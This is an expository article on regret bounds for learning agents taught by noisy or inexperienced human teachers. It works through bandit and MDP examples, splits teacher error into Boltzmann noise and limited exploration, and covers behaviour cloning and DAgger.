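# Regret bounds when learning from a suboptimal or noisy human teacher

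## What does a regret bound promise, and against whom is it measured?

A regret bound is a mathematical limit on how much reward a learning machine can lose, over a stated number of decisions, compared with a benchmark policy. The idea comes from the theory of sequential decisions under uncertainty, where a learner must choose before it knows which choices are good. It also applies to machines that learn from people. A robot may copy a nurse's movements, a chatbot may learn from raters who pick the better of two answers, and a driving system may ask a person what to do at an unfamiliar junction. These people sometimes act erratically, and sometimes act consistently on beliefs formed from too little experience. A regret bound limits how much reward the machine can lose because of their mistakes, given an assumption about how they err.

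Here, the agent is the machine that learns, the teacher is the person it learns from, and the comparator is the policy its performance is measured against.

### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, Slivkins (2019) gives the agent K actions, or arms, and T rounds. In each round the agent picks one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn from that arm's fixed distribution. The agent sees this reward but learns nothing about the other arms. A doctor choosing treatments for a series of patients with the same complaint faces a bandit problem, because the doctor only sees how each patient responds to the treatment given.

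In a Markov decision process, the agent's actions also affect which states it faces later. At each step, the environment is in one of S states and the agent picks one of A actions. The action yields a reward and moves the environment to a new state according to fixed transition probabilities. On a drive to work, the state is the junction where the driver is, the action is the turn, and traffic determines what happens next. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value is the expected total reward from following it from a given starting state. A bandit is the special case with a single state.

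*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) studies the episodic version, in which the agent plays for H steps and then starts afresh, so a mistake can spoil at most one episode. Without restarts, an agent can fall into a trap, a state from which it can never again reach high reward, and the ordinary guarantees no longer apply.

### Computing regret

Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a, μₘₐₓ for the highest of these means, and aₜ for the arm the agent picks in round t. Slivkins defines regret after T rounds as

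R(T) = T·μₘₐₓ − Σₜ μ(aₜ).

Suppose treatment A cures 70% of patients and treatment B cures 50%. An agent that does not know these rates treats ten patients, prescribing A seven times and B three times. Always prescribing A would have produced 7.0 expected cures. The agent's choices produced 7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.5 = 6.4, so its regret is 0.6 cures. This equals the gap between the cure rates, 0.2, multiplied by the three times the agent chose B. Even if nine of the ten patients recover, the regret is still 0.6, because the formula uses the mean reward of each chosen treatment, not the actual outcome. However, the agent's choices depend on earlier random outcomes, so most theorems bound the expected regret.

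In an episodic decision process, total regret is the sum of the regret in each episode. An episode's regret is the value of the optimal policy from its starting state minus the value of the policy the agent followed.

The most important thing about regret is how it grows with T. An agent that knows A is better but still prescribes B to one patient in ten loses 0.02 cures per patient on average, which comes to 20 after a thousand patients and 20,000 after a million. A constant rate of error always gives linear regret, however small the rate. An agent whose regret grows like √(2T) loses about 45 cures in the first thousand patients and about 1,400 in the first million, so its average loss per patient falls from 0.045 to 0.0014 and continues toward zero. Regret that grows more slowly than T is called sublinear, and an agent that achieves it is called a no-regret learner. Despite the name, such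 an agent's total regret may rise forever, as √T does, so long as its mistakes become rare or minor enough.

The example also shows that whether a no-regret learner is the better choice depends on T. The agent with the fixed error rate is ahead until about the five-thousandth patient, so copying a teacher who is always slightly wrong can be worthwhile when T is smaller than that.

### Three differences between guarantees

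Some guarantees are asymptotic, meaning they hold once T is large enough but don't specify how large. The classic example is a lower bound. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ren and Zhang, 2024) credits Lai and Robbins (1985) with the first such result for bandits whose reward distributions have a known parametric form. In Slivkins's version, if an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every bandit, then on each bandit it must, from some round onward, incur regret of at least a constant times ln T. The constant depends on the bandit, and the theorem does not specify the round. Someone with a few hundred demonstrations needs a finite-time bound, which gives a formula that holds for a stated T.

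Finite-time bounds can still be too loose to rule anything out at realistic problem sizes. The bound in Azar and colleagues grows as √(HSAT), up to logarithmic factors, once the number of steps T reaches H³S³A. With ten states (S), four actions (A) and ten-step episodes (H), that is four million steps. But the full bound also contains a term of 2,500·H²S²A times a squared logarithm, which here exceeds 100 million. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so regret over four million steps cannot exceed four million, and the bound rules out nothing at that point. The informative part of the bound is its growth rate. Slivkins remarks that the usual proof technique gives worse constants than a more careful argument would.

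Guarantees also differ in which environments they cover. A worst-case bound holds in every environment of some class, while a Bayesian bound holds on average over a prior, a probability distribution from which the environment is drawn. Suppose treatment A is better in 99 out of 100 clinics and B is better in the other one, with a gap of 0.2 cures per patient in every clinic. An agent that always prescribes A has a Bayesian regret of only 0.002 cures per patient, but it keeps losing 0.2 per patient in the clinic where B is better. Any worst-case bound implies the same bound on Bayesian regret, but not the reverse. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the Bayesian approach can use prior knowledge, while the worst-case approach needs no prior and so cannot suffer from a wrong one.

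Bounds also differ in whether they depend on the difficulty of the particular problem, measured by the gaps between the arms' mean rewards. When the gaps are large, regret of order log T is possible. As the gaps shrink, the gap-dependent bounds grow without limit, and the gap-free bounds, of order √T, become tighter.

### The comparator

The comparator so far has been the optimal policy, but it doesn't have to be. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Learning on Low-Dimensional Manifolds by Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines regret against any fixed reference policy as the reference's expected reward minus the agent's. When an agent learns from a person, the obvious alternative to the optimal policy is the person's own policy.

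The choice can change the verdict completely. Let the teacher be a doctor who prescribes B to everyone, and let the agent copy her perfectly for a thousand patients. Against the teacher, the agent's regret is zero. Against the optimal policy it is 200 cures, and it grows by 0.2 with every further patient. If the agent instead finds out that A is better and switches, its regret against the teacher becomes negative. For a teacher whose habits do not change, the two measures differ by a fixed amount per round:

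regret against the optimum = regret against the teacher + T × (optimal reward per round − teacher's reward per round).

The last term is the teacher's shortfall. A theorem that bounds only regret against the teacher does not limit this term, which grows linearly if it is positive. Much of the difference between the bounds for imperfect teachers depends on whether the agent can reduce the shortfall.

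In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) criticize earlier methods for tasks such as parsing, in which a program makes a chain of linked choices about a sentence, because they guaranteed low regret against a reference policy, which is a weak guarantee when the reference is poor. In their algorithm, the agent follows its own policy to some point in the task and tries each available action there. After each action, it completes the task, sometimes with the reference policy and sometimes with its own, and records the loss. They bound a weighted sum of two regrets, one against the reference and one against every policy that changes a single decision of the agent's. The agent therefore either performs about as well as the reference, with few single changes left that would help, or beats the reference by a wide margin.

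In Chang and colleagues' parsing experiment with an optimal reference, completing every trial with the reference policy attached 90.7% of words to the right parent in the sentence tree, and the mixture attached 90.5%. When the reference chose arbitrary legal moves, the first method scored 75.8% and the mixture 89.4%. However, the agent learned from the true loss of every completed trial, which let it outperform a bad reference. Improvement can also be slow. Chang and colleagues construct tasks in which repairing one decision at a time takes a number of updates exponential in the length of the task.

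In Murphy's definition, the "optimal" policy is only the best one within some chosen class. If the class contains only bad policies, an agent can have zero regret and still perform badly.

### What learning costs without a teacher

An agent that sees rewards can learn without a teacher, so any claim that a teacher helps needs this case as its baseline. But the agent must use some rounds to try arms that look worse, to find out whether they are. Azar and colleagues note that an agent that acts only on its current estimates may settle too early and never find the optimal policy.

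Thompson sampling, introduced in 1933, keeps a probability distribution over possible environments. In each round the agent draws one environment from this distribution, takes the action that would be best there, and updates the distribution with the reward it sees. Suppose treatment A has cured three of four patients and treatment B one of two. A's estimated cure rate is higher, but both estimates are uncertain, so a random draw might give 0.61 for A and 0.66 for B. The agent then prescribes B. Such draws become rare as evidence accumulates, so exploration declines without a preset schedule. For two arms with gap Δ, *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) proves a finite-time bound of order ln T/Δ + 1/Δ³. The second term does not grow with T, but at a gap of 0.01 it is a million. In Markov decision processes the method is called posterior sampling. The agent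 draws a whole decision process at the start of each episode and follows the policy that is optimal for it. Azar and colleagues observe that the early guarantees for posterior sampling covered only Bayesian regret.

Optimistic exploration treats each arm as if it were as good as the evidence still allows. The standard algorithm, UCB1, scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln T/n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried that arm, and the agent picks the arm with the highest score. Suppose T is 10,000, A has cured 70% of 400 patients, and B has cured 50% of 50. A scores about 0.91 and B about 1.11, so the agent prescribes B despite its worse record. If B's average stays at 50%, the agent returns to A after B has had roughly 107 patients. The proof uses the fact that, provided the averages stay within their margins of error, which they almost always do,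 the agent picks a bad arm only while the arm's gap is at most twice its bonus. Since the bonus shrinks with every trial, an arm the agent has tried many times cannot be much worse than the best one.

*Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), which uses both methods as baselines, gives each a regret of order √(KT log T). Slivkins credits Audibert and Bubeck (2010) with removing the logarithm, which leaves √(KT), and no algorithm can improve on that order in the worst case. Suppose K arms all have a mean reward of 1/2, except for one with a mean of (1+ε)/2. Finding the better arm takes on the order of K/ε² rounds. If ε is about √(K/T), T rounds are too few, and the agent keeps picking wrong arms with substantial probability. A loss of order ε in each of T rounds adds up to order √(KT). For ten arms and ten thousand rounds, that is about 316, constants aside, or about 3% of the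 largest possible reward. For episodic decision processes, Azar and colleagues give a corresponding rate of √(HSAT), which matches the known lower bound up to logarithms when T is large.

### What a teacher can supply

A teacher can supply actions. In imitation learning, as Murphy describes it, the agent sees the states an expert met and the actions the expert took, but no rewards. A teacher can also say which of two options turned out better. Slivkins describes a bandit version of this, the dueling bandit, in which the agent picks two arms and learns only which one's reward was larger. A teacher can also give advice on request, when the agent chooses or under a limit on how often it may ask. *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (2016) analyses a student that at each step follows either its own policy or the teachers' combined advice,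 and splits the student's regret into a part for each.

With any of these, the agent may or may not see rewards as well. If it does, it can achieve regret of √(KT) or its equivalent without the teacher, so the teacher's contribution is any reduction below that. If it sees no rewards, it learns only from the teacher and cannot detect some of the teacher's mistakes. For example, two clinics might each offer treatments A and B, with a gap of 0.2 between them. In the first, B is better. In the second, A is better, but the doctor tried it once, saw it fail and gave it up. Both doctors now prescribe B to everyone, so an agent that sees only prescriptions receives identical data in both clinics and must behave identically. Each time it prescribes A, its regret rises by 0.2 in the first clinic, and each time it prescribes B, its regret rises by 0.2 in the second. Its regrets in the two clinics therefore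 add up to 0.2T, so in at least one of them its regret is 0.1T or more, whatever algorithm it uses.

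## How can a person's mistakes be split into noise and limited exploration?

The doctor who gave up treatment A after one failure always does what looks best to her, but she has seen too little to know what is best, so her error comes from limited exploration. Another doctor may know that A is better but sometimes write down the wrong drug because she is always in a rush. This kind of error is behavioural noise, a random departure from the action that looks best to her.

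An agent that watches the rushed doctor for long enough will see her prescribe A more often than B and can infer that she prefers A. Watching the inexperienced doctor for longer does not help, as in the example of the two clinics. A bound on what an agent loses by learning from people therefore needs separate measures of noise and limited exploration.

### The empirical model

An empirical model is an estimate of rewards and transitions based on observed outcomes. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) build one for a Markov decision process. They estimate the reward of an action in a state as the average of the rewards observed there, and the probability of moving to a given next state as the share of tries that led to it. If a driver has turned left at a junction ten times and met a traffic jam three times, she estimates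 the probability of a jam as 0.3. Jiang and colleagues then compute the policy that would be optimal if the model were exact, and evaluate it in the true environment. The planning loss is the difference in value between the truly optimal policy and this one, measured from the starting state where the difference is largest.

Jiang and colleagues apply this construction to algorithms, but it also gives a hypothesis about people. The empirical-model assumption is that a teacher acts optimally, or nearly so, in her own empirical model. She may act badly in the true environment, but only because her model differs from it.

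Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, make a broader assumption of this kind about people. Earlier methods for inferring what a person wants, they point out, usually put bad actions down to random noise or to a known cognitive bias. They assume instead that the person is near-optimal relative to an internal model of how actions affect the world. In their definition, a person in state s picks action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), where

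Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from T(·|s,a), and V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)).

Here R is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor below 1, so a reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ. V is a softened maximum, which exceeds the largest Q by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. All of this is standard except T, which is the transition function the person believes in rather than the true one.

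Reddy and colleagues tested the idea on twelve people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to land between two flags. They recovered an internal model that explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. That alone is weak evidence, because the model was fitted to the players while the real physics was fixed. But a program also used the recovered model to work out where the players were trying to go and help them, which would be hard if the model had captured only noise.

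Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar expert, whose decisions result from an unknown reward function and an internal model of the dynamics. They add a parameter λ for how accurate the analyst believes the expert's model to be before seeing the expert act. This differs from the λ defined below, which describes how knowledgeable the expert is.

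Neither paper requires the internal model to come from experience, so their definition also covers a player who has never understood inertia. The empirical-model assumption is narrower, but it implies that the teacher's errors shrink at a known rate as she tries things more often.

### Boltzmann choice

To describe noise, most of this literature uses Boltzmann choice. Write m(a) for the value a person perceives in action a. She picks a with probability

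p(a) = exp(β·m(a)) / Σ_b exp(β·m(b)).

The parameter β measures how deliberately she chooses. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best-looking action more reliably. With two options, the probability of picking the better-looking one is 1/(1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference in perceived value. For β = 10, that probability is 52% when the gap is 0.01, 73% when it is 0.1 and 95% when it is 0.3, so she makes large mistakes less often than small ones.

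A value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, mostly omit β for this reason. They trace the formula to economics and psychology, where it is called the Luce-Shepard choice rule after work by Shepard (1957) and Luce (1959). Luce's rule gives every option a positive weight, and the probability of choosing an option is its share of the total weight. Boltzmann choice is the case where the weight is exp(β·m(a)).

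Tang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Informed Posterior Sampling*, mention a second way to derive the same formula, the random-utility model associated with the economist Daniel McFadden. Each time the person decides, a new random error shifts her evaluation of each option, and she picks the option that then looks best. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale 1/β, she picks each option with exactly the Boltzmann probability. On this reading, a noisy teacher always tries to pick the best action, but her evaluations fluctuate between decisions.

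A well-known weakness of the formula is that the odds between two options never depend on the other options available. The doctor with β = 10 and a gap of 0.1 prescribes A 73% of the time. If a second brand of B with the same ingredients comes onto the market, the formula lowers that rate to 58%, but a real doctor who knew the brands were identical would have no reason to change it. So the amount of noise that an agent infers can depend on how someone lists the options.

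Boltzmann choice also doesn't specify whether the perceived values are right. Knox and colleagues use it to model how people compare two stretches of behaviour by how far each departs from optimal decisions. Their model accounts for random slips in these comparisons, but not for errors people make because they don't know what is optimal. They note that the model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour when they see it, which will be less true where people have less expertise.

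### A teacher with two parameters

Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning*, model a teacher in a bandit problem who makes both kinds of error. She perceives each arm's mean reward with an independent Gaussian error, which has mean zero and standard deviation 1/λ. She then acts by Boltzmann choice on these perceived means, with parameter β. Hao and colleagues call λ her knowledgeability, β her deliberateness, and the two together her competence. They criticize an earlier model, in which an expert takes the best action with some fixed probability and otherwise picks at random, because it gives the expert perfect knowledge, which they consider unrealistic.

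Tang and colleagues extend this model of the teacher to Markov decision processes. The Gaussian errors apply to the long-run value of each action in each state, and β may vary between states. For example, a driver may be careful at a roundabout but careless on an empty road. The agent knows λ but may not know β. Both papers then bound the regret of an agent that also sees rewards. However, Tang and colleagues assume in their proof that the teacher knows the true values exactly, so it covers noise but not limited exploration.

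The random-utility reading puts both errors into one formula. In a bandit, the arm that the teacher picks in round t is the one with the largest value of

μ(a) + g(a)/λ + Gₜ(a)/β,

where μ(a) is the true mean, g(a) is a standard Gaussian error and Gₜ(a) is a standard Gumbel error. The important difference between the errors is in the subscript. Nature draws g once, when the teacher gains her experience, and every demonstration she ever gives contains the same g. It draws Gₜ afresh in every round. If g were also redrawn each time, it would simply be more noise. If Gₜ stayed the same from round to round, it would look just like ignorance.

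### What each error costs per round

For a bandit, a short calculation shows what the two errors cost. Suppose there are K arms, the teacher's perceived mean m(a) is within ε of the true mean μ(a) for every arm, and she picks arm a with the Boltzmann probability p(a). Let a* be the arm that is truly best. Her expected loss in one round is μ(a*) − Σₐ p(a)μ(a). Adding and subtracting the perceived means turns this into

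[μ(a*) − m(a*)] + [m(a*) − Σₐ p(a)m(a)] + [Σₐ p(a)(m(a) − μ(a))].

The first bracket is the amount by which she underrates the best arm, and the last is the average amount by which she overrates the arms she picks. Each is at most ε. The middle bracket measures how far her choices fall short by her own estimates. It contains only perceived values, so limited exploration cannot make it large.

To bound the middle bracket, write Z for the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, Σ_b exp(β·m(b)). Taking logarithms of the formula gives m(a) = (log Z + log p(a))/β. Averaging this over her choices gives

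Σₐ p(a)m(a) = (log Z − H)/β,

where H = −Σₐ p(a) log p(a) is the entropy of her choices. Entropy measures how spread out the choices are, and it cannot exceed log K, the value it takes when all K arms are equally likely. Since Z includes a term for the best-looking arm, (log Z)/β is at least as large as that arm's perceived mean. So her average perceived value is at most H/β below the best on offer, and the middle bracket is at most (log K)/β. Altogether,

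expected loss per round ≤ 2ε + (log K)/β.

The size of ε depends on how much the teacher has tried. Suppose she has tried each arm n times, independently, and takes the average reward as her perceived mean. Suppose too that the rewards are σ-sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that extreme values are no more likely than under a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Any reward between 0 and 1 qualifies with σ = 0.5. The probability that the average for one arm is off by more than ε is then at most 2·exp(−nε²/(2σ²)). For K arms, the probability that any of the averages is off by that much is at most K times as large. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

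ε ≤ σ√(2 log(2K/δ)/n).

If the rewards are exactly Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the teacher's average over n trials of each arm is also Gaussian, centred on the true mean, with standard deviation σ/√n. Hao and colleagues assume this distribution, with λ = √n/σ. Knowledgeability, λ, therefore measures experience, and a teacher needs four times as many trials to double it.

### Two teachers with nearly the same loss

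Suppose two arms have means of 0.6 and 0.5, and rewards are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first teacher knows the means exactly but has β = 10. Since β times the gap is 1, she picks the better arm with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), which is about 0.73. Her expected loss is 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.027 per round.

The second teacher always picks the arm that looks best to her, but she has tried each arm only 25 times. Each of her averages has a standard deviation of 0.5/√25 = 0.1, so λ is 10. The difference between her two averages has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1 × √2, or about 0.141. She prefers the worse arm if this difference is negative, which has a probability of about 0.24. Averaged over the results she might have seen in her trials, her loss is 0.24 × 0.1, or about 0.024 per round, though any particular set of results makes her lose either nothing or 0.1 in every round.

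Suppose an agent sees 100 demonstrations from one of these teachers and adopts the arm that appears more often. For the first teacher, the probability that the majority is wrong is below 3 in 100,000 by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to fall from its expected value. The exact probability is under one in a million, even if a tie counts as wrong. For the second teacher, all the demonstrations show the same arm, so the probability stays at 0.24 however many demonstrations the agent sees. The second teacher would need well over a thousand trials of each arm to be as reliable as the majority of the first teacher's 100 demonstrations.

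The table adds a third teacher, who has both faults.

| Teacher | Probability of picking the worse arm | Expected loss per round | Probability that the majority of 100 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the means, β = 10 | 0.27 | 0.027 | under 0.000001 |
| No noise, 25 trials per arm | 0.24 | 0.024 | 0.24 |
| β = 10 and 25 trials per arm | 0.32 | 0.032 | about 0.24 |

The third teacher, who has explored too little and also chooses noisily, loses less than the other two combined. When her experience has misled her, a random error in her choice can lead her to the best arm, so some of her errors cancel. The bound 2ε + (log K)/β adds the two losses without accounting for this cancellation.

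The bound is also loose in other ways. For the first teacher it gives (log 2)/10, or 0.069, when the true loss is 0.027. For the second it gives 0.59 at 95% confidence, which is uninformative because the most she can lose is the gap of 0.1. With two arms, a direct calculation gives much tighter bounds. Whatever the gap between the arms, the first teacher never loses more than about 0.028 per round, and the second never loses more than about 0.024 on average. This is because each mistake loses little when the gap is small, and both teachers rarely make mistakes when it is large. The gap of 0.1 in the example is close to the worst case for both.

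Repeating demonstrations therefore removes noise, but not an error in the empirical model they all share. Across a thousand rounds, an agent that follows the majority has an expected regret of almost zero with the first teacher and 24 with the second.

To get this benefit from the first teacher, the agent has to do more than imitate her. If it copies her frequencies, it prescribes the worse arm 27% of the time, as she does, and its expected regret over a thousand rounds is 27. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) discusses this problem for an agent that sees only a noisy expert's trajectories. Fitting the trajectories closely makes the agent resemble the noisy expert, but showing that the agent also resembles the expert without the noise requires a further argument. If that expert's empirical model was wrong, removing the noise does not correct the model's errors.

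The example also shows that a single number can't fully describe a teacher's quality. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) describes each imperfect expert by ξ, a known upper bound on how far the expert's performance falls below an optimal expert's. This suits the paper's purpose of narrowing down the possible reward functions with the help of an optimal expert whom the agent also observes. But two experts with the same ξ can differ completely in how much an agent gains from watching them for longer.

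### How a longer horizon changes the costs

In a Markov decision process, the value of an action includes the rewards that follow it. If a driver wrongly believes that a road is usually clear, she overrates every turn that leads to it. The further ahead she plans, the more of these errors affect her decisions. With a discount factor γ, the weights on all future rewards add up to 1/(1 − γ), so this number serves as the length of the horizon. It is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

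A noisy teacher who knows the true long-run values and picks among A actions by Boltzmann choice loses at most (log A)/β of long-run value at each step. Her total loss is at most (log A)/β times the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so this bound grows linearly with the horizon while the bound per step stays the same.

Limited exploration grows faster. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, study the policy that is optimal in an empirical model built from N observed transitions for every action in every state, with the rewards known. They split its loss much as in the bandit calculation, into the error in evaluating the truly optimal policy, the error in evaluating the chosen policy, and a middle term. The middle term is never positive here, because the chosen policy is by definition the best one in the empirical model. The loss from any starting state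 is at most of order

√(log(·)/((1 − γ)³N)),

where the logarithm depends on the number of states and actions and on the required confidence. Apart from logarithms, no method can do better in the worst case.

In this bound, the total loss from limited exploration grows as the horizon to the power 3/2, so the loss per step grows as the square root of the horizon. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the total loss from limited exploration can grow about 32-fold, compared with 10-fold for noise. A teacher would then need a thousand times as many trials of everything to keep the total loss unchanged, or ten times as many to keep the loss per step unchanged. The bound applies to a teacher without noise, since the theorem covers only policies that are optimal, or extremely close to it, in the empirical model.

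The hardest part of Chen and colleagues' proof is bounding the error in evaluating the chosen policy. Ordinary statistical bounds apply to the truly optimal policy because it does not depend on the data. But the teacher chose her policy because it looked good in her data, and it may have looked good by luck. To handle this, for each state, Chen and colleagues build a substitute model without that state's data, show that its values are almost the same as the original model's, and then use the omitted data as if it were fresh evidence.

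An exponent of 3/2 is possible because errors from random sampling partly cancel over many steps, but errors from other sources may not. Wei and colleagues bound the performance gap between an expert and an agent that has estimated the expert's policy and a model of the dynamics. In their bound, the policy error term grows linearly with the horizon and the dynamics error term grows quadratically. Their theorem is about an agent's mistakes, but a similar calculation applies to a teacher whose beliefs about the dynamics are wrong for reasons other than sampling error. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 can then multiply her loss by about a hundred.

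A teacher can limit the harm from an inaccurate model by planning less far ahead. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision processes with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99, and computed policies from small samples. Policies that planned with a lower discount factor often did better in the true environment, and the best planning horizon grew with the amount of data. They also proved a bound on the loss, with one term for looking too few steps ahead and one for errors in the model. If a teacher plans with 0.9 when the true factor is 0.99, the first term alone is 90 out of a possible 100, so the experiments are more convincing than the bound.

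Someone who seems short-sighted may be responding sensibly to a lack of experience. An agent that assumes she plans over the full horizon would have to attribute her behaviour to noise or strange beliefs.

### Where the split breaks down

The conclusion about repetition depends on the noise being independent from one demonstration to the next. Real slips often come in runs, because a doctor who is tired in the morning is usually still tired an hour later. Suppose the first teacher's error stays the same for ten patients and then changes, so that 100 demonstrations contain only ten independent choices. The probability that the majority fails to favour the better arm then rises from under one in a million to about 10%. The longer a mood or habit lasts, the more its effect resembles that of a mistaken belief.

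Similarly, mistaken beliefs do less harm when they differ between teachers. If nine teachers like the second one each run their own 25 trials of each arm, the majority is wrong about 4% of the time, compared with 24% for one teacher alone. Pooling their results and comparing the averages would lower this to about 1.7%, because it takes into account how strong each teacher's evidence is, which votes do not show. But if all nine learned from the same trials, for example from the same textbook, they all vote the same way and the error rate stays at 24%. The benefit therefore depends on the number of separate bodies of experience, which an agent that sees only actions may be unable to count.

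Errors can also be correlated across arms, unlike those of the two-parameter teacher. If a doctor tried both treatments in a year when her patients were unusually healthy, both averages are too high. This does little harm, because only the difference between them affects her choice. With a correlation of 0.5, the second teacher prefers the worse arm 16% of the time instead of 24%. If she instead split a fixed group of patients between the treatments, and most of the frail ones happened to receive A, then A's average is too low and B's is too high. With a correlation of −0.5, she is wrong 28% of the time. The bound 2ε + (log K)/β still holds because it does not require independence between arms, but the formula for how often she is wrong no longer applies. Errors are normally correlated in a Markov decision process, because a driver's error about a motorway affects her estimates for both roads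 that lead to it.

Jiang and colleagues' bounds, like Chen and colleagues', also assume the same number of samples for every action in every state, which rarely holds for people. Chen and colleagues state that a learner in this setting can draw samples from wherever it likes, so it has no need to explore. A person can gather experience only in the situations she reaches, and she mostly repeats what has worked. If the second teacher had divided her 50 trials into 45 of one arm and 5 of the other, the probability that she prefers the worse arm would rise from 24% to 34%. A single λ could not describe her, because she would know one arm three times as precisely as the other.

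A person's choices about what to try can also bias her estimates. Suppose treatment A cures 70% of patients, and many doctors each try it once. The 30% who see it fail abandon it and continue to believe that it never works. The other 70% keep using it and, after many patients, correctly estimate its cure rate at about 0.7. The average estimate among all the doctors is then about 0.49, because those who saw a failure stopped before further trials could correct their estimates. People who learn by doing therefore tend to be too pessimistic about whatever they abandoned, whereas the Gaussian model assumes that errors are centred on the truth. Averaging over more doctors, each with separate experience, would not remove this bias.

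Some errors do not come from a lack of trials. Reddy and colleagues cite a classic finding that people's judgements about projectiles are closer to Aristotle's physics than to Newton's, because people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. Everyone has seen thousands of objects fly, so limited exploration hardly explains this error, and it is too consistent to be noise. Temporal inconsistency, such as planning to save money next month and never doing it, does not fit either category well. The bandit calculation can include such errors if they are bounded. If a teacher's perceived means would still be off by up to b after endless trials, then ε is at most b plus the sampling error, and the bound on her loss per round contains a term 2b. More experience or more demonstrations would not reduce this term, and more teachers would help only if their biases differed.

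## How well can an agent do if it sees only the teacher's actions?

When an agent never sees a reward, the theorems bound its regret relative to the teacher. To get its regret relative to an optimal policy, add the teacher's own shortfall. The theorems differ mainly in how regret grows with the number of steps in a task, written H throughout this section, and in whether they compare the agent with the teacher as she behaves or with the teacher without her random slips.

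### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, in which the agent trains a classifier on the teacher's demonstrations to predict the action from the state. Its weakness is that the training examples cover only states the teacher reached. A driver who keeps to the middle of her lane never shows how to steer back from the verge, so an agent that drifts there has no example to follow.

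*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) describes how much worse than the teacher an agent can do if it sees only her actions. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the agent disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states she visits. Over H steps, they disagree Hε times on average. After the first disagreement, the agent may reach an unfamiliar state and incur the maximum cost on every remaining step, of which there are at most H. The agent's total cost can therefore exceed the teacher's by as much as H²ε.

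Some tasks do behave this way. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006), in which the agent predicts a sequence one item at a time, each from the item before. In training the agent sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own previous output. If there are only two possible items and a wrong input leads to a wrong output, one error makes every later prediction wrong until a second error reverses it. An agent with a 1% error rate in training makes about 29 mistakes on average in a sequence of 100, compared with one if it always saw the correct previous item.

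The quadratic bound takes ε as given. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* credits Foster and colleagues (2024) with a newer result that bounds regret in terms of the number of demonstrations, n. The agent has a finite class Π of candidate policies that includes the teacher's, and it picks the one that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. If the teacher is deterministic, the probability that the agent departs from her actions anywhere in the task is then at most of order log|Π|/n, whatever H is. The extra steps in a longer task don't raise this bound because each demonstration also contains more steps to learn from. A departure can lose at most the largest total reward the task offers, so the regret per task is at most that amount times log|Π|/n, up to a constant. If the teacher sometimes acts at random, the general bound shrinks only as √(log|Π|/n).

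### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy, which predates that result, was to let the agent ask the teacher about the states it reaches itself. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), has four steps in its simplest form:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the agent trains a first policy on her states and actions.
2. The agent performs the task with its current policy, and the teacher says what she would have done in each state it reached.
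3. The agent adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
4. After N repetitions of steps 2 and 3, the agent keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The proof treats each repetition as a round of online learning. In round i the agent commits to a policy πᵢ, and the loss of any policy is the rate at which it disagrees with the teacher in the states that πᵢ reaches. Choosing the policy with the lowest total loss over all past rounds is a no-regret strategy if the agent uses a suitably curved substitute for the raw error rate. So the average loss of the agent's N policies is at most ε_N + γ_N, where ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight and γ_N is the average regret, which falls roughly as 1/N.

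At least one of the N policies does no worse than their average. That policy disagrees with the teacher in at most a fraction ε_N + γ_N of the states it reaches itself, whereas cloning bounds disagreement only in the states the teacher reaches.

It remains to turn disagreements into costs. Imagine that the agent performs the first t steps and the teacher takes over for the rest. Delaying the handover by one step matters only if the two disagree at that step. In that case it adds at most u, the most that one wrong action can cost when the teacher finishes the task. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end takes H such delays, so

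agent's cost ≤ teacher's cost + uH(ε_N + γ_N).

The γ_N term in this bound is at most a constant after about uH rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming unlimited trial runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, Ross and colleagues' guarantee requires on the order of u²H² rounds.

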